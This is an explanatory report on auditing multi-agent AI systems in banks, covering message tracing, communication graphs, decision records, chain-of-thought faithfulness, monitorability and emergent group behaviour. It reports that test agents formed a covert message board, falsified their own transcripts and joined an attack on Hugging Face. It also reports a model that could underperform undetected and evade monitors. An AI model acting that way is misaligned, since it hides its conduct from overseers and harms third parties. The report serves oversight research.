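The fields above belong to one research tool, but Microsoft has proposed a common span for messages between agents. *Azure AI Foundry* (paulshealy, 2025), an October 2025 post on the company's developer blog, lists additions to OpenTelemetry that Microsoft worked on with Outshift, part of Cisco. They include a span called `agent_to_agent_interaction`, which would sit beneath the span for running an agent. The post refers to code changes that OpenTelemetry had already merged, but this does not mean that the whole list had become standard.

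OpenTelemetry hadn't adopted this span by late April 2026. Its page on agents then listed spans only for agents, workflows and tools, and the predefined operations on that page didn't include messages between agents. OpenTelemetry has made more progress on other items on Microsoft's list, and now has fields for evaluation scores.

The existing `invoke_agent` span covers part of the gap. It can show that the orchestrator started the document agent, and it can include the text if content capture is on. It fits less well when two running agents exchange several messages or when one agent reads a file that another wrote. Microsoft says it has built its additions into its own products and its packages for several other frameworks. A bank would have to add the message spans itself for any agents it runs outside these.

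### A warning that disappears between two agents

Suppose the decimal point in the wholesaler's scanned accounts is faint. The document agent reads the revenue as £12m but marks the figure "low confidence". Under the bank's rules, the credit agent must refer any application with a low-confidence revenue figure to a loan officer, who would open the page and see £1.2m. But the orchestrator leaves the mark out of its short summary for the credit agent.

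| Step | What the record contains about revenue |
|---|---|
| Document agent sends its result | £12m, page 7, low confidence |
| Orchestrator receives the result | £12m, page 7, low confidence |
| Orchestrator sends its summary | £12m |
| Credit agent receives the summary | £12m |
| Credit agent applies the lending policy | £12m |

Both messages arrived exactly as their senders wrote them, so the hashes match on each link and a check for lost or altered messages would find nothing. The mark disappeared between the second and third rows, while the orchestrator was writing the summary. To detect this, the bank has to compare what the orchestrator received with what it sent on.

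The last row matters because an agent doesn't always pass everything it receives to its model. If the conversation grows too long for the model, the software may cut older text before the next model call. The credit agent could then receive the mark but not pass it to its model, and only a record of the text in that call would show the loss.

Comparing a summary with its source requires the full text. A preview holds only a short piece of a message, so it could easily miss a warning near the end. Hashes show only whether two texts differ. Since a summary always differs from its source, comparing hashes can't distinguish a harmless summary from a dangerous one.

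The bank could automate the check by making agents exchange important figures as structured data, which A2A allows. The document agent would send the amount, the page number and the confidence mark as separate fields, and an ordinary program would block any later message that contained the amount without the mark. If the agents write free text, a person or another model has to compare the messages, and either could overlook a missing mark.

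Ramasamy, in *Response to Consultation*, made a related argument to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. He works for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, but responded in a personal capacity. He considers the hand-off, rather than the model, to be the unit of risk in these systems, because no single agent's record explains what earlier agents left out. He also wants human reviewers to see what the system didn't consider. The loan example supports his point, since a loan officer who saw only the credit agent's file couldn't know that a warning had existed. His response doesn't measure how often hand-offs fail.

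### Building a communication graph

A communication graph shows which agents passed information to which others. A bank can build one from the records as follows:

1. Draw a point for every agent, shared file and shared database entry.
2. For every matched pair of send and receive spans, draw an arrow from the sender to the receiver, and attach the time and the message ID.
3. When an agent writes to a file or database entry, draw an arrow from the agent to that entry. When another agent reads the same version, draw an arrow from the entry to the reader.
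4. Keep unmatched messages as loose arrows, because they show where records are missing.

When a message waits in a queue, the program that receives it may start a new trace. AWS recommends attaching a separate correlation ID to each message, so that the sender's and receiver's records can be linked even when their trace IDs differ.

In the loan example, the orchestrator exchanges one request and one reply with each of the five agents. The graph has ten arrows, arranged in a star around the orchestrator. It contains a path from the document agent to every other agent, so at first sight the misread figure could have reached all of them.

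The times rule out the path to the identity agent, which got its only message at 0.2 seconds and finished at 5.3. The document agent didn't send its result until 14.1 seconds. The figure could have reached the credit, pricing and payment agents, because the orchestrator called them later, at 14.3, 25.2 and 32.9 seconds. An investigator should therefore follow only paths on which each arrow is later than the one before it.

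Even such a path shows only that the revenue figure could have been passed along it. The orchestrator might have sent the payment agent just the amount and the account number. To confirm that the message included the revenue figure, the investigator needs the message's text or a reference number attached to the figure.

The graph is also useful when nothing has visibly gone wrong. The bank can list the links that its design permits and look for arrows outside the list. For instance, the list would leave out a link from the document agent to the payment agent, because the document agent has no need to write to it. AWS describes a service map in its own monitoring software that draws the interactions between agents and shows unexpected communication. An unexpected arrow might come from an attack or from a software update whose new links nobody added to the list, so somebody has to investigate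 it.

### When the other agent belongs to another firm

If the bank buys its identity checks from a supplier, its records contain the request it sent and the answer it received. The supplier's agent may have asked two other agents and ignored one of them, and the bank wouldn't see this.

A single trace can technically record the whole chain. *Tracing Remote Agents*, from the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, explains how two services can share a trace ID across A2A. Without this, developers have to match each service's logs by hand. But a shared trace ID doesn't give the bank access to the supplier's spans, so the contract has to grant that access. Even then, the supplier may share only part of the record, to protect other customers' data and its own methods.

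### When the message isn't text

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and calculates with them before it produces its next word. In some research systems, one model passes these numbers directly to another, which saves the work of writing and reading text. If the document agent sent its result to the credit agent this way, the bank could record the time, sender, receiver and numbers, but nobody could read the numbers as "£12m, low confidence".

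The records would also be larger. If a model used 4,096 two-byte numbers for each token, a message of 400 tokens would need about 3.3 MB, compared with roughly 1.6 KB as text. Systems that pass on numbers from several layers of a model would need more.

A bank that reaches its models through ordinary text interfaces is unlikely to meet this problem soon, because both models have to take each other's internal numbers as input. The bank could also forbid such exchanges for decisions it must be able to explain. Even a readable text message can carry meaning that a human reader misses.

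### When agents use a channel that nobody instrumented

The best-documented case of an unrecorded channel comes from OpenAI, which ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skills in July 2026. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July they posted over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

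OpenAI says it discovered only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. METR didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, so it couldn't explain in its report why nobody recognised the board as a problem sooner. According to OpenAI, agents had already been using such boards in training since May.

A graph of communication over the permitted channels would have shown no links between the agents. However, their messages were stored in a shared internal service that OpenAI ran for another purpose, among about 20 million entries. OpenAI later copied these entries, and METR compared the messages with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

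The investigators could see how the group had organised itself by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. METR chose 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work from this coordinator, sometimes through other agents. An investigator who read only one agent's transcript would have missed most of this structure.

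METR also tested whether its records were complete. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts were missing a small part, though, so METR thinks it had a little over 90% of what the agents did there. A bank could test its own agents' records the same way, by picking received messages at random and looking for the matching send steps.

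About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had manipulated to show one command while a different one ran. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out that it had missed subtler ones. A bank should therefore store its message records where the agents have no permission to change them, and compare them with logs from the systems the agents use.

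There was so much text that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits over six days. The agents made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, so METR couldn't rule out that they had given a misleading account. The broad findings on the number of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the detailed accounts of events, which the investigators couldn't always check by hand.

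The incident is weak evidence of how often agents in banks would do something similar, because loan agents work under very different conditions. OpenAI had asked its agents to break into software, many of them had impossible tasks, and some of the company's safeguards were switched off for the test. A bank can still look for the same gap in its records by giving each agent its own login and comparing all reads and writes on shared systems with the links it permits between agents. If the document agent regularly writes to a folder that only the payment agent reads, and nobody designed that link, the bank should find out what the files contain.

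## Recording why an agent decided as it did

After the wholesaler defaults, an investigator wants to know why the credit agent approved the loan. "The reason" could mean any of the following:

- The inputs and rules in force: revenue of £12m, and a policy that caps the loan at a quarter of revenue.
- The stated reasoning: the text in which the model set out its reasons before it approved the loan.
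- The cause of the output: whatever would have changed the decision if it had been different.

The policy justification for a decision, the model's stated reasoning and the actual cause can differ. Suppose the orchestrator's summary also contained the phrase "valued customer since 1998", and the model would have approved the loan because of that phrase even if the revenue had been too low. The policy would still justify the approval, and the stated reasoning might still cite the cap, but the phrase would have caused the decision. A bank can store the inputs, rules and stated reasoning, but it usually has to find the cause by experiment.

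### The decision record

A decision record collects what the bank needs to know about one decision. Much of this information is already in the trace, spread over several spans. The table shows an example record for the credit agent, with invented values.

| Field | Entry for the credit agent |
|---|---|
| Identifiers and time | Trace a3f1…, span 7; 14 January, 10:31 |
| Agent | Version 2.3.0; hash of its instructions; list of its tools |
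| Model | Name requested; exact version that answered |
| Settings sent to the model | Temperature 0; seed 42 |
| Inputs and their sources | Loan of £600,000, from the application; revenue of £12m, from page 7 of the accounts through the document agent |
| Rules applied | Lending policy 14: cap of 25% of revenue, or £3m; result: pass |
| Stated reasoning | The full text, marked "full" (or "summary") |
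| Outcome | Approve £600,000 |
| Source of the outcome | The model's reply (not a default value) |
| Accountable person | Head of business lending; no human review |

(Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and the seed is the starting number for that randomness.)

Two fields in the table guard against errors that occurred in research logs. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed records of agents that handled invented financial cases. The logs gave a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the software had left that setting out of its requests. The software also inserted a default decision, such as "investigate", whenever it couldn't find a valid one in the model's reply, and the logs didn't distinguish these defaults from the model's own decisions. If the loan system did this with "refer to a loan officer", a formatting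 error would look like a cautious decision by the model.

Repeating the decision later requires a more detailed record. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, also logged the versions of the operating system and software libraries, a digest that identifies the model file, and the version of the document collection. With these, an investigator can work from the documents as they stood on the day of the decision, even if somebody has since replaced them.

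The record covers only the credit agent. It points to page 7, but the explanation of how £1.2m became £12m belongs in the document agent's own record.

### The argument for storing the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. It seems natural to store this text and treat it as the reason for the decision. The argument needs four premises:

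1. The bank can get the reasoning text.
2. The stored text is complete.
3. The text is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that in fact shaped the decision.
4. Somebody can read and understand it.

How much of a model's reasoning a bank can record depends on the supplier. A bank that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, gets everything the model writes. OpenAI and Anthropic have returned only summaries of the reasoning for many of their models. Logging tools can't recover what is missing. The AgentTrace framework by AlSayyad and colleagues, for example, extracts reasoning only where the provider's interface supplies it. A summary can also leave out a doubt, just as the orchestrator's summary left out the "low confidence" mark. The bank should therefore record whether it received the full reasoning text or a summary.

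The record is incomplete if the bank keeps only the explanation in the model's final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which open-weight models had followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. The hint appeared in the reasoning but not the final answer in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts but in none of the 819 final answers.

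Young found these mentions by searching for keywords, including ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation". A long reasoning text could easily contain these words by chance, so the gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks. It is still large enough that a bank shouldn't treat the final explanation as a substitute for the reasoning.

### Whether the reasoning is faithful

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* is the usual starting point for faithfulness. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint.

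The study used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion and a leaked answer key. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in this study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful explanations were longer than faithful ones, so detail is not a sign of honesty. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

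Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, which made 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters a model used for each token predicted it only weakly.

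The results depend heavily on the method used to judge the text. Young's main figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the answer depended on the hint. A second method searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | According to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
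| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the professor's opinion, the two methods differ by 43 percentage points on the same texts. Much of the gap probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor without saying that the model relied on him. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 74.8% here, against 39% in Anthropic's study, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints. There may also be some error in the other direction, because each question had only one run without a hint. A few of the switches could therefore be chance variation, in which case the hint had no influence for the reasoning to mention.

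These percentages therefore don't measure how often a bank's credit agent gives unfaithful reasoning, but they do show that reasoning can leave out a decisive factor and that the rate varies a great deal between models. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without planted hints. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

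### How much a monitor can learn from the reasoning

Reasoning can be useful without being a perfect account of the cause. Monitorability measures how well a reader, usually another AI model, can detect a property of interest from what a model writes. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, used a score that works as follows:

1. Run the model with and without a cue, such as a user's guess at the answer. Suppose it succeeds in 80% of runs with the cue and 20% without.
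2. Divide the difference by the success rate with the cue. Here, (80 − 20) / 80 = 75%, so the model owes at least 75% of its successes with the cue to the cue itself.
3. Count how often the monitor finds that the model relied on the cue in those successful runs, say 60%.
4. Divide the monitor's rate by the minimum share, and cap the result at 1. The score is 60 / 75 = 0.8.

A monitor that flagged every run would get a perfect score of 1. Another measure, g-mean², avoids this problem. In its basic form, it multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and doesn't flag 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses this measure for a new language model, Beam. Beam matched an existing model, GLM-5.3-Flash,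 on tests of whether a monitor could identify the steps a model had taken. This comparison doesn't establish that either model is good enough for lending.

How easily a monitor can detect an influence on a decision also depends on the type of influence. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a result from MonitorBench, a collection of monitorability tests. A monitor detected a condition that shaped the intermediate steps more easily than a planted answer that mainly affected the final response. The influence of the credit agent's revenue figure is probably easier to detect, because the model needs the figure to calculate the cap. The influence of a note such as "the branch manager expects an approval" would be harder to detect, because the model can adopt the conclusion without using the note in any calculation.

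A newer model can be harder to monitor than an older one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that monitorability was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths.

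The drop in incriminating information is the most relevant finding for a bank. The evasion results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide, an instruction that a credit agent normally does not have. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But a bank that replaced Sol with Astra could get less informative reasoning from an otherwise better model, so it should repeat its own monitoring tests before it switches.

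The cause of the drop is unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped design, in which the model passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, allowing more calculation without more text. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that small looped models were systematically harder to monitor than comparable ordinary ones, although more loops lowered the score on some tasks when the model was told to hide the cue. According to Fortune, several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that its precedent could lead other companies towards models whose reasoning nobody can read.

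Storing the reasoning is still useful. METR has argued that reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful, and Young's data support this. Out of every 100 answers that followed a hint, about 88 had reasoning that mentioned the hint, but only 33 mentioned it in the final answer. A bank that kept only the final answers would lose most of these signs. If the credit agent writes that it relied on the phrase "valued customer", the bank has good grounds to investigate, but the phrase's absence from the reasoning wouldn't show that it had no effect.

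### Whether anyone can read it

The main obstacle to reading the agents' reasoning is its volume. In *Lie to Me*, the median length of the reasoning for a single multiple-choice question ranged from 827 tokens for one model to 3,818 for another. If the loan agents write 1,000 tokens in each of 15 model calls, each application produces about 11,000 words, which take 45 minutes to read. People can therefore read only selected cases and have to leave the rest to AI monitors.

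Even a short text may be hard to follow. Young cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developers trained without first showing it examples of good reasoning. Its chains of thought mixed languages and were difficult to read.

With a suitable supplier, the bank can store the full text of a model's reasoning. This text often reveals what influenced the model, but the bank can't treat it as proof of what caused a decision.

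### Changing one input and running the decision again

A bank can test a cause directly by changing one input and repeating the decision. For the wholesaler's loan, this would work as follows:

1. Restore the credit agent, model, settings and inputs from the decision record.
2. Run the decision several times with revenue of £12m, to see how often the agent approves the loan when nothing has changed.
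3. Replace £12m with £1.2m, leave everything else the same, and run it the same number of times.
4. Compare the approval rates.

If the agent approves the loan in all 20 runs at £12m and in none at £1.2m, the revenue figure made the difference. The test doesn't show which figure is correct, so somebody still has to check the accounts. The bank can also test a factor that the reasoning never mentioned, by removing "valued customer since 1998" and keeping the revenue the same.

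Khatchadourian, in *Replayable Financial Agents*, distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the tester supplies fixed responses. If a controlled replay returned the policy tool's old answer, the agent would receive the new revenue of £1.2m with the old cap of £3m, and the test would be meaningless. The policy tool has to recalculate the cap, while the customer database should return the data it held on the day. If the test includes the payment agent, its payment tool must be simulated so that the bank doesn't send another £600,000.

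Changing one input at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the revenue alone, or a director's guarantee alone, would have been enough for the agent to approve the loan. Removing just one of them wouldn't change the decision, so the bank might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. It has to remove both to see their effect. It should also change related figures together, because revenue of £1.2m beside a yearly profit of £2m would make no sense.

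In a simulated banking test in *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), an assistant proposed giving a customer access to a referral offer, and a second AI model checked whether to allow it. When the date showed that the offer had expired, the checking model still allowed the proposal in 18 of 20 runs if it could read the assistant's written rationale, but in only 1 of 20 if the rationale was removed. Another checking model blocked the expired offer in all 40 runs. Removing the rationale also shortened the input, which may have affected the decisions. The test covered one selected task, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The result suggests that stored reasoning can mislead whoever reads it, including an AI monitor.

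### How often a decision repeats

Changing an input is informative only if the same input usually produces the same decision. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely next token, but its output can still vary. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, which produces tiny rounding differences. If two tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the text that follows. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a test in which a large model at temperature zero gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests.

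Their own experiments, at IBM, covered five models and three tasks: answering questions about the annual filings of three large US banks, writing database queries, and summarising client messages in a fixed format. They ran each model on each task 16 times at a temperature of 0 and 16 times at 0.2, for 480 runs in total. The table shows the percentage of identical outputs at each temperature.

| Model | Filings (0 / 0.2) | Queries (0 / 0.2) | Summaries (0 / 0.2) |
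|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 / 56.3 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Granite-3-8B | 100 / 87.5 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75 / 56.3 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3 / 25 | 100 / 100 | 87.5 / 87.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5 / 12.5 | 12.5 / 31.3 | 12.5 / 12.5 |

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work, and label the largest model "non-compliant". Their evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. The label is their own classification, and they tested only one model of the largest size, so its design or the software that ran it could explain the result as well as its size could. Sixteen identical outputs are also compatible with a true consistency rate as low as 80.6%, according to the paper's own confidence intervals. The test counts a harmless change of wording as a failure,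 whereas an applicant mainly cares whether the decision stays the same.

Khatchadourian's later paper, *Replayable Financial Agents*, tests whether agents repeat their decisions and, separately, whether they repeat the steps that led to them. It uses 2,957 recorded runs on two invented tasks: assessing suspicious transactions and handling errors in financial data. On the data task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%.

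These percentages depend on the number of runs. If an agent makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10%, the probability that three runs all agree is 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%. For eight runs of the same agent, it is about 43%. A bank should therefore compare models over the same number of runs.

In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* tested newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with three runs on each of 100 cases. This time the score was the share of runs that matched the most common result for the case. After Khatchadourian excluded cases with invalid records, decisions matched in 95.1% of runs for Terra and 94.2% for Sonnet. When he compared the full sequence of tools, inputs and results, the scores fell to 51.5% and 45.0%. The lowest possible score with three runs is 33%, so the agents seldom took exactly the same steps.

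Some of these differences are trivial, such as a reworded note to a human reviewer. Others change the evidence the agent finds. In one case, Sonnet called the same tools in the same order in all three runs, but in one run it used a different phrase to search the history of earlier fixes. That search found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases. Sonnet made the same decision in all three runs.

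Changing the inputs is therefore a practical way to test the loan decision, if the bank compares decisions and uses enough runs. About one run in twenty departed from the usual decision in these experiments, so a single changed decision could be chance. Twenty approvals at £12m and twenty refusals at £1.2m would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The bank should run the test soon after the decision if it can, because the supplier may have withdrawn the model by the time the wholesaler defaults.

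However, repeatability is no evidence that a decision is right. *DFAH-Bench* also tested two AI models that check proposed banking actions, using cases with known correct answers. One model repeated its verdict 98.7% of the time, but only 54.5% of its decisions were right. The other repeated its verdict 93.1% of the time, and 82.6% of its decisions were right. Similarly, the credit agent would approve the wholesaler's loan every time it received the £12m figure.

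### What the bank can tell a declined applicant

Suppose the document agent had read the accounts correctly and the credit agent had refused the £600,000. The bank's records would support some statements about the refusal better than others, whatever the law requires the bank to explain.

| Statement to the wholesaler | Evidence |
|---|---|
| "We used yearly revenue of £1.2m, from page 7 of your accounts." | The recorded input and its source |
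| "Our policy caps this loan at a quarter of revenue, which is £300,000." | The policy version and the policy tool's result |
| "Revenue of £2.4m would have met this rule." | Arithmetic |
| "With revenue of £2.4m, our system would have approved the loan." | Repeated runs at £2.4m, with the other inputs unchanged |
| "Nothing else affected the decision." | None, because the bank can test only the factors it thinks of |

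The bank shouldn't present the model's stated reasoning as the cause of the refusal. It can truthfully tell the wholesaler that the system produced this explanation, which is a much weaker claim. Repeated runs also leave some doubt, because even if the agent refused the loan in all 20 runs, the true chance of an approval could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

The bank can give a firmer answer if an ordinary program enforces the cap and the model cannot override it. The program refuses every loan above the cap, so the bank knows that the rule was enough to cause the refusal, whatever the model wrote. This fits the Financial Stability Board's consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which suggests using more explainable AI where appropriate and feasible, or adding other controls. The report also notes that banks remain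 more cautious about using AI in core financial decisions, partly because of concerns about explainability.

Even then, the document agent may have misread the revenue. The bank should therefore tell applicants which figure it used and which page it came from, since they are the most likely to notice a mistake.

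## Emergent behaviour: what the group does that no single agent shows

A pattern in a group's behaviour is emergent if no single agent's record is enough to tell whether the pattern occurred. To test this, an investigator examines each agent's complete record separately, including its inputs, messages, reasoning and actions, and checks whether the pattern could still be either present or absent.

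The two restaurant loans meet this definition because neither credit agent's record shows whether the other agent lent anything. The wholesaler's loan doesn't meet it, because the document agent's record is enough to establish the misreading: it links the page showing £1.2m to the output of £12m.

Whether a pattern is emergent therefore depends partly on what the agents record. If the two credit agents had reported to an orchestrator that kept a running total of restaurant lending, the breach would have appeared in the orchestrator's record and counted as an ordinary limit violation.

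The table separates four situations that look similar from outside.

| Situation | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bug | The payment agent drops a digit from account numbers | The fault is in one agent's record and recurs when that agent runs alone |
| Error passed along a chain | The misread revenue | One agent's output differs from its source, and correcting it prevents the damage |
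| Correlated behaviour | Copies of one model all sell after the same headline | Each agent does the same when it runs alone on the same input |
| Interaction | Two pricing agents keep each other's prices high | Agents act differently when the others' actions change, although no single action is wrong |

Emergent patterns can arise because agents behave alike or because they respond to each other, though some researchers call only the second kind emergent. If agents behave alike because they share a model, the bank can address the pattern by varying the models or staggering the agents' actions. If they respond to each other, it has to change what they can see or what they are trying to achieve.

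### Twelve treasury agents

Suppose a bank has twelve agents that each manage the cash of one business unit. Each agent may move up to £5m an hour without approval, and the treasury desk as a whole may move £40m. One morning a news service reports that another bank, where all twelve units keep deposits, may lose its credit rating. Within a minute every agent withdraws £5m. The desk has moved £60m, £20m over its limit.

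No individual log shows a problem. Each contains the headline, a sensible assessment of the risk, a £5m transfer and a passed check against the agent's own limit. The agents sent each other no messages, so the message log is empty. Each agent's log would look the same if the other eleven agents had done nothing.

The individual limits add up to £60m, so the bank was relying on the agents rarely acting together. If each agent independently moved its full £5m in 10% of hours, nine or more would do so in the same hour, exceeding the desk limit, about once in six million hours. If all twelve follow the same signals, they would exceed it in 10% of hours. The average amount moved per hour is £6m in both cases, so averages wouldn't reveal the difference.

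An ordinary program that added up all transfers before releasing each one would have stopped the ninth transfer. The bank could also cut each agent's limit to £3.3m, but then no agent could use the desk's spare capacity on a quiet day. Both solutions work only for totals that somebody has thought of. A program that adds up transfers by desk wouldn't detect it if agents on several desks withdrew money from the same bank.

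Giving the agents different models may help less than it seems. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 language models that found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers. The paper's own analysis finds that in systems where agents' actions feed back into their environment, correlated errors don't average out as the group grows.

Averaging the agents' answers reduces error less when their errors are correlated. If n agents make errors with variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). Twelve agents therefore reduce the variance to a twelfth of a single agent's if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 54% if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more agents can't bring it below 50%.

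### A formal test

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) proposes a way to test for group structure using only data on what the agents did. The test relies on mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero if A and B are independent, and one bit if B is the result of a fair coin toss and knowing A is enough to determine it.

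Let Xₖ,ₜ be what agent k did at step t, and let Vₜ be a quantity that describes the whole group, such as the total amount moved. Riedl's main score, which he calls the practical criterion, looks ahead by ℓ steps:

S(ℓ) = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊ℓ) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊ℓ)

The first term measures how well the group's present predicts its future. The sum adds up how well each agent's present action predicts that future. A positive score means the group as a whole carries information about its future that the agents, taken separately, do not.

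For example, suppose two treasury agents each move money in or out every hour, with both directions equally likely. They move it in the same direction in odd hours and in opposite directions in even hours. Let V record whether the directions match. The value of V in one hour perfectly predicts its value in the next, which gives 1 bit. Neither agent's direction alone helps predict whether they will match in the next hour, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

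The twelve treasury agents would score very differently. Suppose they always move money in the same direction, and the group's present direction provides 0.5 bits of information about its next one. Each agent's direction provides the same 0.5 bits, so the score is 0.5 − 12 × 0.5 = −5.5. If the headlines arrive at random, past moves don't help predict the next one and the score is zero. A bank that treated only positive scores as a warning would miss the £60m in either case. Riedl acknowledges that when agents duplicate each other's information, the score can be negative even if the group also has the structure he is looking for.

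#### The guessing game

Riedl tested his measures on a game in which ten agents each pick a whole number from 0 to 50, and their numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, and they don't know the group's size or each other's numbers. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

If all ten agents follow the same strategy, they can easily get stuck. When their guesses must add up to 175, ten guesses of 17 make 170 and ten guesses of 18 make 180. The group can succeed only if its members guess different numbers, for example if five guess 17 and five guess 18.

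Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. Besides the practical criterion, he measured how much information about two agents' next guesses could be found only by looking at both agents together. He also measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error.

| Condition | Groups with a significant pair result | Prediction from three agents |
|---|---|---|
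| Plain instructions | 37% | About zero |
| Each agent also gets a personality and background | 44% | About zero |
| Each agent also gets an instruction to consider what others might do | 18% | Clearly above zero |

Telling agents to think about the others made it easier to predict the group's course from its members' guesses. It also led more agents to settle into distinct roles, such as consistently guessing high. However, the success rate didn't differ significantly between the conditions. Neither complementary nor duplicated information alone predicted success, although groups with more of both did better. A high score therefore doesn't show that a group is working well or that it is causing harm.

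The practical criterion is also too weak to pick out individual groups. About 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. Tests that combined all the groups found a highly significant effect, which could happen if a weak effect is spread over many groups. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a combined test of the same criterion found no significant effect (p = 0.66), although a different test found an effect in two of the three conditions. A bank has only one treasury desk, so evidence that appears only across hundreds of groups is of limited use to it.

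#### What the test would need from a bank

To apply the measure to its treasury agents, a bank would need:

- the amount each agent moved in every time step, including zeros, on a common clock;
- a group quantity that somebody chose before looking at the data;
- a long series in which the models and instructions stayed the same;
- the outside signals that the agents received.

Outside signals, such as a run of bad headlines, could make the group's behaviour predictable even if the agents ignored each other. Riedl handles a similar problem by removing time trends and comparing the results with shuffled data and with simulated agents that respond to the feedback but don't coordinate. A bank could make its own comparison by replaying the recorded signals to each agent separately.

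The practical criterion needs relatively little data. Riedl sorts each quantity into high or low, so every term in the formula requires a table with four cells. A desk open eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would produce 2,000 hourly steps, but a change of model halfway through would leave 1,000 for each version. The loan agents are a poor fit for the test because they do different jobs and have no natural total. The test also can't work on independently sampled traces.

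### How errors grow across agents

The way agents are arranged affects how likely an error is to reach the final result, although an error passed along a chain isn't itself emergent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four arrangements of several agents. It tested 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. All arrangements had the same tools and the same overall budget for reasoning.

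In the independent arrangement, agents work separately and a program joins their answers without checking them. In the centralised arrangement, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In the decentralised arrangement, agents debate with each other. The hybrid arrangement combines an orchestrator with direct messages between agents. The last column below is calculated from the share of tasks solved.

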